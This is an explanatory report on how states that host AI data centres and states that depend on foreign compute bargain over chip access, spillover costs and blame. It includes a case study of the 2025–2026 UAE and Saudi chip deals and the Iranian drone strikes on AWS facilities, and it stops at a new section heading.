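# Bargaining between compute-hosting and compute-dependent states over frontier AI

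## What compute-hosting and compute-dependent states bargain over

Frontier AI, the most capable AI models available at a given time, runs on large clusters of specialised chips, and a few countries hold most of those clusters. The processing power of these chips is called compute. A compute-hosting state has large AI data centres on its territory, whoever owns them. A state is compute-dependent if its firms and government rely on compute or models that someone abroad controls. Many countries are both, because they have data centres but need foreign companies to run them and foreign chips to fill them. States in the two positions negotiate at summits and through licences, contracts and threats. They bargain over access to AI, the harms AI imposes on outsiders, and blame when something goes wrong.

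Bargaining over access covers which foreigners may buy chips, rent computing time or use a model, in what quantity, on what conditions and for how long. The duration of supply may matter more than the price to a hospital or tax office that has rebuilt its work around a model. No country can stockpile AI capabilities, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A supplier might cut off a foreign customer to push up prices, to keep scarce capacity for other purposes or to comply with sanctions.

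A spillover cost falls on people outside the activity or deal that causes it. A data centre draws on the same grid and often the same water supply as its neighbours, while the users it serves may live on another continent. Such costs already affect where companies build. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) reports that Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have slipped down the ranking of data centre locations over two years because of local constraints, and that companies now give heavy weight to whether they can overcome or work around residents' objections.

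Governments have reason to bargain over who takes the blame for harm, because whoever accepts it may also have to pay compensation and submit to inspection. The blame could fall on the developer of the model, the company that runs the servers, the government that licensed the supply, or the state whose agency chose to use it. The case of an OpenAI agent in the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raised this problem between two friendly countries.

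### Where access can be cut

Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. During development, engineers design the model and train it by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, until it performs well. Training uses more compute than any other part of development. In deployment, chips run many copies of the finished model at once to answer users' requests. Each answer takes little compute, but millions of them add up to a great deal, so a country that never trains a frontier model still needs chips somewhere to serve its people.

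Anyone can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models once they are in circulation. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, so Sastry and colleagues call compute "excludable". They add that large clusters are hard to hide, officials can measure computing power, and a few companies dominate the key steps of chip-making. A stage of supply is a chokepoint when few actors control it and others cannot quickly replace it. Models can also be excludable, as long as the developer keeps the weights secret and lets customers reach the model only through its own or its partners' servers.

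These properties let a government or company cut off access to chips, data centres or models, and the effects arrive at very different speeds.

States usually restrict the supply of chips through export controls, laws that require government permission, typically a licence, to supply goods, software or technology to foreigners. When officials refuse a licence, new chips stop arriving but installed ones keep running, so the loss builds up over years as they age. Smuggling further weakens the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

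Data centres matter separately because of remote access, which lets customers use chips over a network without possessing them. An operator can close a customer's account. A government can order its own companies to do so, or it can make the supply of chips depend on whom the data centre serves. The US Commerce Department did the latter in November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule requires suppliers to have a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 760 H100s.

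Cutting off access to the model itself is the quickest method, since the developer can refuse requests from a given country within hours. Foreign users of Anthropic's models lost access this way in June 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that commercial products already vary by location. Anthropic lets customers confine processing to the United States, OpenAI limits free access to a list of supported countries, and Amazon's cloud offers models region by region. A customer who loses a hosted model can switch to an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to run, but running it still requires enough chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also warn that any version running in a local data centre will fall behind unless its provider keeps updating it.

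### Territory, operators and chip vendors

A country may host AI compute that others can switch off. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. They examined nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a press account of the research, reports that these providers had 225 cloud regions, each a cluster of large, interconnected data centres. Of these regions, 132 had AI chips. They were spread across 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure fit for training.

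A different government may have legal power at each level. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies both principles to data centres. It treats the operator as a "jurisdictional hook" through which its home government can demand records, customer checks or the enforcement of rules at a data centre abroad. The United States and China already have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. At the chip level, a state can use export controls, which reach buyers who have no other tie to it.

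Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the example of a data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya. Control over it would be split between Kenya, Microsoft and the United States. As the host, Kenya could inspect the site, tax the operator and require certain data to stay in the country. Microsoft would decide which customers got capacity, subject to US law. Kenya would have no automatic control over models that customers trained there, and would depend on a foreign supply chain for replacement chips. If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop serving a Kenyan ministry, Kenya could fine the company or even seize the building, but it would struggle to keep the service going. The United States would be the controlling state in this case, meaning a state whose law can stop the supply of chips, cloud services or models, wherever the servers are.

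Hosting still has some value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government finds it easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. The host government can also insist on local partners and encourage the transfer of knowledge. The operator's home government may claim jurisdiction, but that doesn't guarantee it will prevail. Where two governments give an operator conflicting orders, Richardson and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states.

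The gap between location and company nationality appears throughout the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and records which ones each country takes part in. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese companies supply one element, but activity in Vietnam accounts for four, including the assembly and testing of semiconductors. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor local activity establishes government control by itself, since the Swiss companies may produce abroad and foreigners may own the plants in Vietnam.

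### Who hosts, who owns and who supplies

Epoch AI has the most recent figures on where AI compute is located. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, it calculated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter and a weaker source, gives the yearly breakdown: a US share of roughly 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If the newsletter copied the numbers correctly, the concentration is growing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give similar shares for 2025, with about three-quarters of advanced computing clusters in the United States, 14% in China and less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in the European Union. Their figure for China is higher,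 probably because they counted clusters instead of chip deliveries.

Most other countries have little compute. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud infrastructure that sorted countries into a "Compute North" able to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Wealth explains part of the pattern. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the world's co-location capacity (data centre space that several customers rent) in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. That figure includes ordinary computing as well as AI. The Bank also stresses that compute trades easily across borders, so a government may do better to rent it than to build its own.

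Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These companies often build outside the United States, so their 71% and the 72% on US soil cover different but overlapping sets of chips. The owners of chips are not always their users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that the location of AI supercomputers is also a poor guide to who uses them, because customers can reach many of them over the internet.

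Concentration is greatest in chip design and manufacturing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon, with Huawei at a small but growing share. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. So some chokepoints are outside the United States, and Washington depends on them.

Richardson and colleagues studied how far American control of data centres extends abroad. They compiled 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, together worth $360 billion. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. They ran an AI-assisted search for each of 193 countries and checked every entry by hand. For each project they recorded the operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. American companies operated 18%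 of the projects but 48% of the total value, because their projects were larger. Among projects that mentioned AI, American companies operated 27% of projects and 56% of value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% of value, most of it inside China. Operators from the host country itself accounted for only 11% of value. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed chips.

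They then estimated the share of world compute that the US government might reach through territory or through operators. They added 48% of the remaining 46% to the 54% of capacity inside the United States, which gives about 76%. Using the AI share of 56% instead of 48% gives about 80%. However, the 54% covers data centres in general. Replacing it with Epoch AI's figure of 72% for AI compute on US soil gives about 88%, or 82% if American companies operate none of the 10% in China. This rough arithmetic combines a sample from 2024 with an estimate from 2026, so it supports little beyond the general conclusion that US law reaches most of the world's AI compute.

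The review's main weakness is that 36% of the value had no known operator. American companies operated about 75% of the rest, so their 48% share of the total may well be too low. However, Chinese projects are hard to find in public records, and the review used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. Its estimate that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value also wrongly counts Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the figure is about 49%. Even so, a government that pays for a data centre at home in the name of sovereignty has perhaps an even chance of ending up with a foreign operator, and probably a higher chance if it is a large AI site.

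### Dependence as a source of power

Economists usually treat trade as a gain for both sides. Albert Hirschman accepted this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), but argued that a country's gains from trade also give its partner power over it, because the partner can hurt it by stopping. The larger the gain, the greater this power. Hirschman called this the "influence effect" and distinguished it from the "supply effect", by which imports add directly to a country's economic and military strength. His main case was Nazi Germany, which took a large part of the exports of small countries in south-eastern Europe. The German market was vital to Bulgaria, but Bulgarian trade was minor for Germany, so Germany could threaten to end the trade with little harm to itself.

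Dependence is similarly unequal in compute. If 72% of new AI compute goes to the United States, all other countries share the remaining 28%, and each of them except China is a small customer. An American supplier that lost one of them would be little affected, given the demand at home, while the customer might lose most of its frontier AI. Hirschman later qualified the argument in a 1978 essay, observing that a dominant country tends to give little attention to any single small partner, whereas the small partner thinks about the relationship all the time and may put up with more to change it.

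Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes two aspects of dependence. Sensitivity is the harm a state suffers before it can adjust its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adjusted. Suppose a tax office runs on a model in a foreign data centre and the supplier withdraws it. The office stops work, and its losses over the following weeks measure its sensitivity. A year later it may have moved to another provider, or to an open-weight model on whatever chips it can find. Its vulnerability is what it still loses then, in money or in quality of service. Keohane and Nye held that vulnerability is the better guide to power, because a state with a good alternative can withstand a threat. Later scholars of "weaponised interdependence" added that a state's position in a network matters as well as its dealings with any one partner.

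The shares in the previous pages show how much disruption a cut-off would cause at first. They don't measure vulnerability, which depends on how much of that disruption substitutes could remove and how quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from project approval to running chips at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, excluding the earliest planning stage. A German government that started building on the day of a cut-off would wait more than three years and would still need a chip supplier. China is the obvious alternative, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Adjustment is therefore slow for the most capable systems, and the remaining loss is likely to be large. For routine tasks that an older or smaller model can handle,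 adjustment should be much faster and the loss much smaller.

### Dividing the gains

Dependence affects bargaining through the outside option, which is what a party gets if no deal is made. John Nash gave the standard rule in "The Bargaining Problem" (1950). He asked what division two rational parties would reach if it had to meet four conditions: it leaves no gain unclaimed, treats parties in identical positions alike, does not depend on the units used to measure each party's benefits, and does not change if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. Only the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options meets all four.

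Let the deal be worth V, and let the outside options be h for the host and d for the dependent. If the host receives x, its gain is x − h and the dependent's gain is V − x − d. The two gains always add up to V − h − d, the surplus. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each side gains half the surplus. With equal bargaining power, therefore, each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

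host's share = h + (V − h − d) / 2

dependent's share = d + (V − h − d) / 2

Suppose a deal to supply AI services is worth 100. Without it, the host state could sell the capacity elsewhere for a net benefit of 10, and the dependent state could use a mix of other suppliers, worth 30 to it. The deal creates a surplus of 60. If the two states split that evenly, the host receives 40 and the dependent state 60. The dependent state then builds its public services on the supply and lets its other arrangements lapse, so its outside option falls to 0. If the host now reopens the terms, the surplus is 90, and an even split gives the host 55 and the dependent state 45.

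| | Before the dependent builds | After it has built |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal | 100 | 100 |
| Host's outside option | 10 | 10 |
| Dependent's outside option | 30 | 0 |
| Surplus | 60 | 90 |
| Host's share | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 + 45 = 55 |
| Dependent's share | 30 + 30 = 60 | 0 + 45 = 45 |

The deal is worth the same as before, but the host gains 15 only because the dependent state's outside option has become worse. Under the rule, each unit a party loses from its outside option reduces its share by half a unit.

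This is called hold-up, which means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot take back. Economists including Benjamin Klein and Oliver Williamson developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why a company might buy its supplier instead of contracting with it. Compute-dependent states have fewer remedies because they cannot buy the American cloud industry, but they can try to keep their outside option strong. Brookings (2026) recommends such an approach, which it calls "managed interdependence." Governments would map their dependencies layer by layer, diversify suppliers and partners, and set technical standards that let them move services between providers. In the invented example, a dependent state that kept its outside option at 30 would still get 60. A second supplier can therefore be worth paying for even if the state never switches to it.

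Hold-up can also favour the host. A foreign company cannot move a data centre's building or grid connection, so a government may raise taxes or add conditions after they are built, a pattern that political economists call the obsolescing bargain. The need to replace chips limits this leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that IT equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost and needs replacing every three to six years. If a government demands too much, the operator might not install the next generation of chips there.

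Hold-up does the most damage when the weaker side foresees it. Suppose that adapting its services would cost the dependent state 20, which the example has so far ignored. If it could count on receiving 60, it would adapt, because the 40 left over is more than the 30 it can get elsewhere. If it expects the host to demand more later, it expects to receive only 45, which leaves 25 after the cost of adapting, so it stays with the patchwork. The host then gets 10 instead of 40. Both sides would have been better off if the host could have committed to the original terms.

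James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) put this difficulty at the centre of international politics. Fearon argued that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and he set out to explain why they sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. No court above states can enforce their promises, and a state that expects to be stronger next year cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. The argument applies to supply as well as war. A US administration can promise an ally chips and model access for ten years, but its successor writes its own licensing rules, and the ally will have grown more dependent in the meantime.

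### What the rule leaves out

Even in theory, the effect of a fallback depends on whether a party can use it while the talks continue. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that an option a party can take only by leaving the talks for good has no effect unless it is worth more to that party than the deal. In the example, neither 10 nor 30 is better than an even split of 100, so each side would get 50 both before and after the dependent builds. Nash's rule with the numbers above is better suited to a situation where supply has stopped and both sides rely on their fallbacks while they negotiate. This describes a cut-off reasonably well, but fits an ordinary contract renewal less well because the service is still running.

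The rule also covers only two parties, and bargaining over AI usually involves more. The Kenyan example already involves two governments and a company. Private firms own most of the compute, so officials who promise an ally access are usually promising something their government doesn't own. The firms' interests also differ from those of their governments. A chip company loses revenue when Washington restricts its sales, as Richardson and colleagues note, so it has good reason to lobby for looser rules. A cloud provider may prefer a foreign customer that its government distrusts.

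Both sides in the example know all the numbers, but real negotiators have to guess at each other's outside options, and each gains by making its own look better than they are. This mixture of private information and incentives to misrepresent it was Fearon's other main explanation for war. The top of the range for smuggled chips in China is more than five times the bottom, which suggests how badly an outsider can misjudge what a state could do without a deal. A host that underrates its partner's fallback may demand too much and end up with no agreement. The parties can divide a quantity of chips at any point, but some other things they want are hard to divide, such as a government's admission that it was responsible for an incident.

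Finally, the rule treats each state as a single actor with one set of preferences. In a host country, the treasury may want the tax revenue from a data centre while its neighbours object to the noise and the electricity bills, and a government facing an election may reject a deal that would benefit the country as a whole. Ministries disagree too. ChinaTalk reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November 2026 rule on rented compute, while enforcement falls to the Commerce Department, whose secretary has been accused of stalling an earlier crackdown on chip diversion. To predict its access for next year, a foreign government has to guess which part of Washington will prevail.

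## Chips for energy and capital in the Gulf, 2025–2026

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plentiful energy, empty land and large state investment funds, but neither makes advanced AI chips. In 2025 both arranged to host American-designed chips on a very large scale. They offered money and fast construction, and the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, just after his administration said it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide limits on chip exports. On 15 May he and the Emirati president unveiled a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with a capacity roughly equal to the output of five nuclear power stations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42 as the builder and describes the computing power as reserved for large American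 cloud companies and other approved providers. G42 is an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Saudi Arabia made its deals through Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain and Amazon Web Services agreed to jointly invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone". Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips for the first phase of a separate 500-megawatt cluster. Humain says it wants to process 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030, which would take far more chips than the US government has announced for it.

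### What each side promised

A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. American companies operating in the UAE would get 400,000 of them, and the Emirati company G42 would get 100,000. TechInformed reports that the agreement runs at least through 2027 and could extend to 2030. The UAE can use more computing capacity than G42's share provides, because Emirati ministries and firms can also rent it from the American operators. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished first phase could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models.

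Washington's main security concern was that China would obtain the chips or gain access to them. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel from the sites, require logs that auditors can check, and give American officials a right to inspect. The two governments also promised tighter checks on who rents the computing power. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports a broader pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, more than twice the UAE's annual economic output. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that investment would have happened anyway.

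The US government approved the chip exports in stages. The first licences, in October 2025, covered several billion dollars' worth of chips for American customers, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). None went to G42. A US official said the licences followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. These quantities were small compared with the plans. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, draws more than 200 megawatts for about 100,000 chips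 of a slightly older type, so 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts.

The United States made its largest concession on 10 July 2026, during the war with Iran, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as European countries, South Korea and India. The United States and Israel had begun striking Iran in February, and the UAE had joined them, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

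Under the rule described in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, may now import AI chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud business, Core42, have the same right for 270 days, or until early April 2027 if counted from the day the rule took effect. To keep it, they must by then have become "U.S. companies" or won a new approval. Other Emirati firms, including state-owned corporations, still need a licence. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the UAE's new status.

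### Four deals compared

The Gulf projects differ in how much control the host gets. Chavez compared four of them in October 2025, before most of the licences were issued, using public documents and press reports.

| Deal | Who runs the computing | Who owns the site | Safeguards beyond ordinary export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 (UAE, 2024) | Microsoft | G42 | Binding agreement between the two companies |
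| Stargate UAE (2025) | American firms, as expected | G42 | General US–UAE partnership |
| AWS–Humain AI Zone (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | AWS runs the cloud, Humain its own models | Undisclosed | None disclosed |
| Nvidia–Humain (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

Microsoft's arrangement has the most detailed safeguards. The company paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. The two firms then signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is a contract between companies despite its name, although both governments had a say in it. A joint committee reviews compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. The agreement seems to cover only systems Microsoft operates, so it would not apply to Stargate UAE.

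At the other end, Humain would own and run the Nvidia-supplied cluster itself. Export licences can restrict where its chips go and who uses them, but Chavez argues that they give Washington little ongoing view of what happens inside the cluster. He also warns of "drift", in which an operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand more, then extra cooling and another building. Each step could look compliant, but the site would end up far larger than the one American officials reviewed.

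### What is running

No public report by mid-November 2026 confirmed that any part of Stargate UAE was in service. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country*, a newswire release of 17 November 2026, still described them as "supposed to be live this year". According to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive of a state-owned AI company said that work "never stopped" during the war, and the first stage was almost complete.

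Demand is less certain. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, another Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had planned to take 20% of the 5-gigawatt campus but had not signed a lease by September. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress". In early November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public-sector uses of AI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Microsoft has a separate 200-megawatt data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

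### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, described the obsolescing bargain, the form of hold-up that favours the host, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He based it on foreign-owned mines and oil fields. Before a mine exists, the company can go elsewhere and risks finding nothing, so a government that wants its investment offers low taxes and a long concession. Once the mine is producing, that risk has passed and the company cannot move the mine. Local staff also learn how to run it. The original terms now look too generous to the government, which raises taxes, demands a share of ownership or takes over the mine.

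In 1987, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested the theory on manufacturing in developing countries. He found that the pattern it predicts was much weaker in industries where technology changed quickly, because the host country kept needing the company's next product.

At Stargate UAE, much of the sunk capital belongs to the host. G42 reportedly funds and owns the campus, and Emirati utilities are building power stations to supply data centres. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports a $980 million gas plant built specifically for them and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that will deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. If American licences stopped, G42 could not fill its buildings with new chips, while a tenant that had not signed a lease would have much less to lose. Vernon's argument that sunk capital weakens an investor's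 bargaining position therefore applies here to the host, which has invested its own money and needs foreign tenants.

Microsoft's data centre is closer to the case he had in mind. A government that seized the site would get working chips but would have to keep replacing them at high cost. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of 1 gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more. About 80% of that is IT equipment that lasts three to six years, so replacements would cost roughly $7 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt, and American export law could stop the new owner from buying them. The government might not get the models either, because Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design that would isolate chips and model weights physically and in software. The seized chips could still run open-weight models, so the site would have some value, but that value would shrink each year.

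Short of seizing a data centre, the host can withhold electricity or permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity when new. A power cut at a similar 200-megawatt site would cost the operator nearly $400 million a month in lost revenue. The host would lose rent and electricity sales and damage its reputation with other investors.

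A data centre thus gives the host some of the power that Vernon described, but how much depends on the age of the chips. The host's power should be greatest just after a new generation is installed, when the operator has most to lose, and weakest when the chips are nearly worn out and the host wants new ones. An operator can limit its exposure by installing chips in smaller batches.

### How much a Gulf site is worth

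The host's power also depends on how easily companies could build elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated this with a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The model compares the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes with projected revenue over twelve years, and accounts for how long each country needs to get a site running. The data came from public records, investment research and industry interviews.

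Delay has the largest effect in the results. For an American data centre with a lifetime value of about $10 billion, a one-year delay costs roughly $550 million, or 5.5% of that value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million. Delay is expensive because it postpones revenue while money already committed earns nothing.

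The UAE ranked first, mainly because it builds fastest, and the United States ranked second. The gap between them was only 3.5% of the data centre's value, so an American company would lose little by building at home. By this estimate, the UAE could not charge much more for its site before losing this advantage. Its lead would grow if the company ran out of places to build in the United States, where grid connections are slow. With an extra year's delay there, the United States falls to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

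The researchers acknowledge that these rankings rest on uncertain assumptions, because companies keep much of the relevant data private. A 5% rise in revenue would increase a data centre's value by about 8.5%, more than twice the Emirati advantage, so small differences between countries could easily disappear with better data.

### Whose leverage?

The first argument for American leverage is that chips age and Washington can stop the next shipment. American firms were also expected to operate the AI systems at Stargate UAE and to receive four-fifths of the chips entering the country. G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, which weakened its outside option. The 270-day limit adds pressure because G42 loses access unless it satisfies American officials again. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly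 American investors, which would place the UAE's main AI company under US law wherever it operated.

Chavez also explains how Gulf states could gain leverage over the United States. Gulf money helps to finance American AI companies, which may avoid positions on human rights or regulation that would offend their investors. A chip company might favour a Gulf customer over public agencies at home. Foreign capital could also influence American export decisions. The financial ties have grown since he wrote. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

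Some of the money went to the president's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. According to Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers*, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the stake when she criticised the July 2026 rule, as well as reports that sensitive technology might reach China. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

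The timing is evidence against Vernon's explanation for the UAE's better terms. Between October 2025 and July 2026, G42 went from receiving none of the first chips to importing them without a licence, before Stargate UAE had opened. American companies had too little capital at stake there to explain the change. The war against Iran is a more likely reason. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes the Commerce Department as writing that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the campaign. Saudi Arabia had also offered capital and energy but did not get the same status. However, officials would have given a respectable reason whatever their motives, and the comparison with Saudi Arabia cannot separate the effect of the war from that of business ties.

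The United States is probably in the stronger position if relations break down, because it can stop supplying chips and its companies can build elsewhere. While relations are good, the UAE has considerable influence over whether Washington would want to cut off supply. Chavez notes that revoking a licence is expensive and politically difficult, and that officials tend to do it only after the damage is done.

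### Iranian attacks on data centres

Iran struck back on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began. At about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, "objects" hit an AWS data centre in the UAE, "creating sparks and fire", according to the company's status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the power. On 2 March AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. It reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, as quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

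AWS divides each region into separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, more than the system could handle. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the ride-hailing company Careem among the businesses affected. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military. AWS declined to comment on the claim.

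A second disruption hit Bahrain on 24 March. Amazon blamed drone activity but did not say whether a drone had struck the site, according to btw.media's *AWS Bahrain Cloud Disrupted After Drone Activity*. More than six months after the first attack, over 130 services were still down or impaired in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and only five in each country had recovered. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers permanently lost data.

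Iran threatened AI sites as well. In April its armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing Stargate UAE, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that data centres across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

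Emirati officials are reconsidering the 5-gigawatt campus. Four people told Reuters in September that it would probably become a network of smaller sites around the country. Officials are also considering air defences and underground buildings, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase is expected to stay where it is, with added protection. G42 said work was going as planned. Dispersal would make a single attack less damaging, but The National points out that every site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, and that large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

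Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two war scenarios for the UAE, published in June.

| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added construction delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding IT | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

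In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE falls from first place to sixth. The insurance figures may be too low. The researchers cite an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. If that was the price for a year, the rate was five times the one in their prolonged-war scenario. But prices may have fallen since, and an owner might insure only part of a site. The scenarios also leave out the air defences and underground construction that officials began considering after the strikes.

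### Who pays when a host becomes a target

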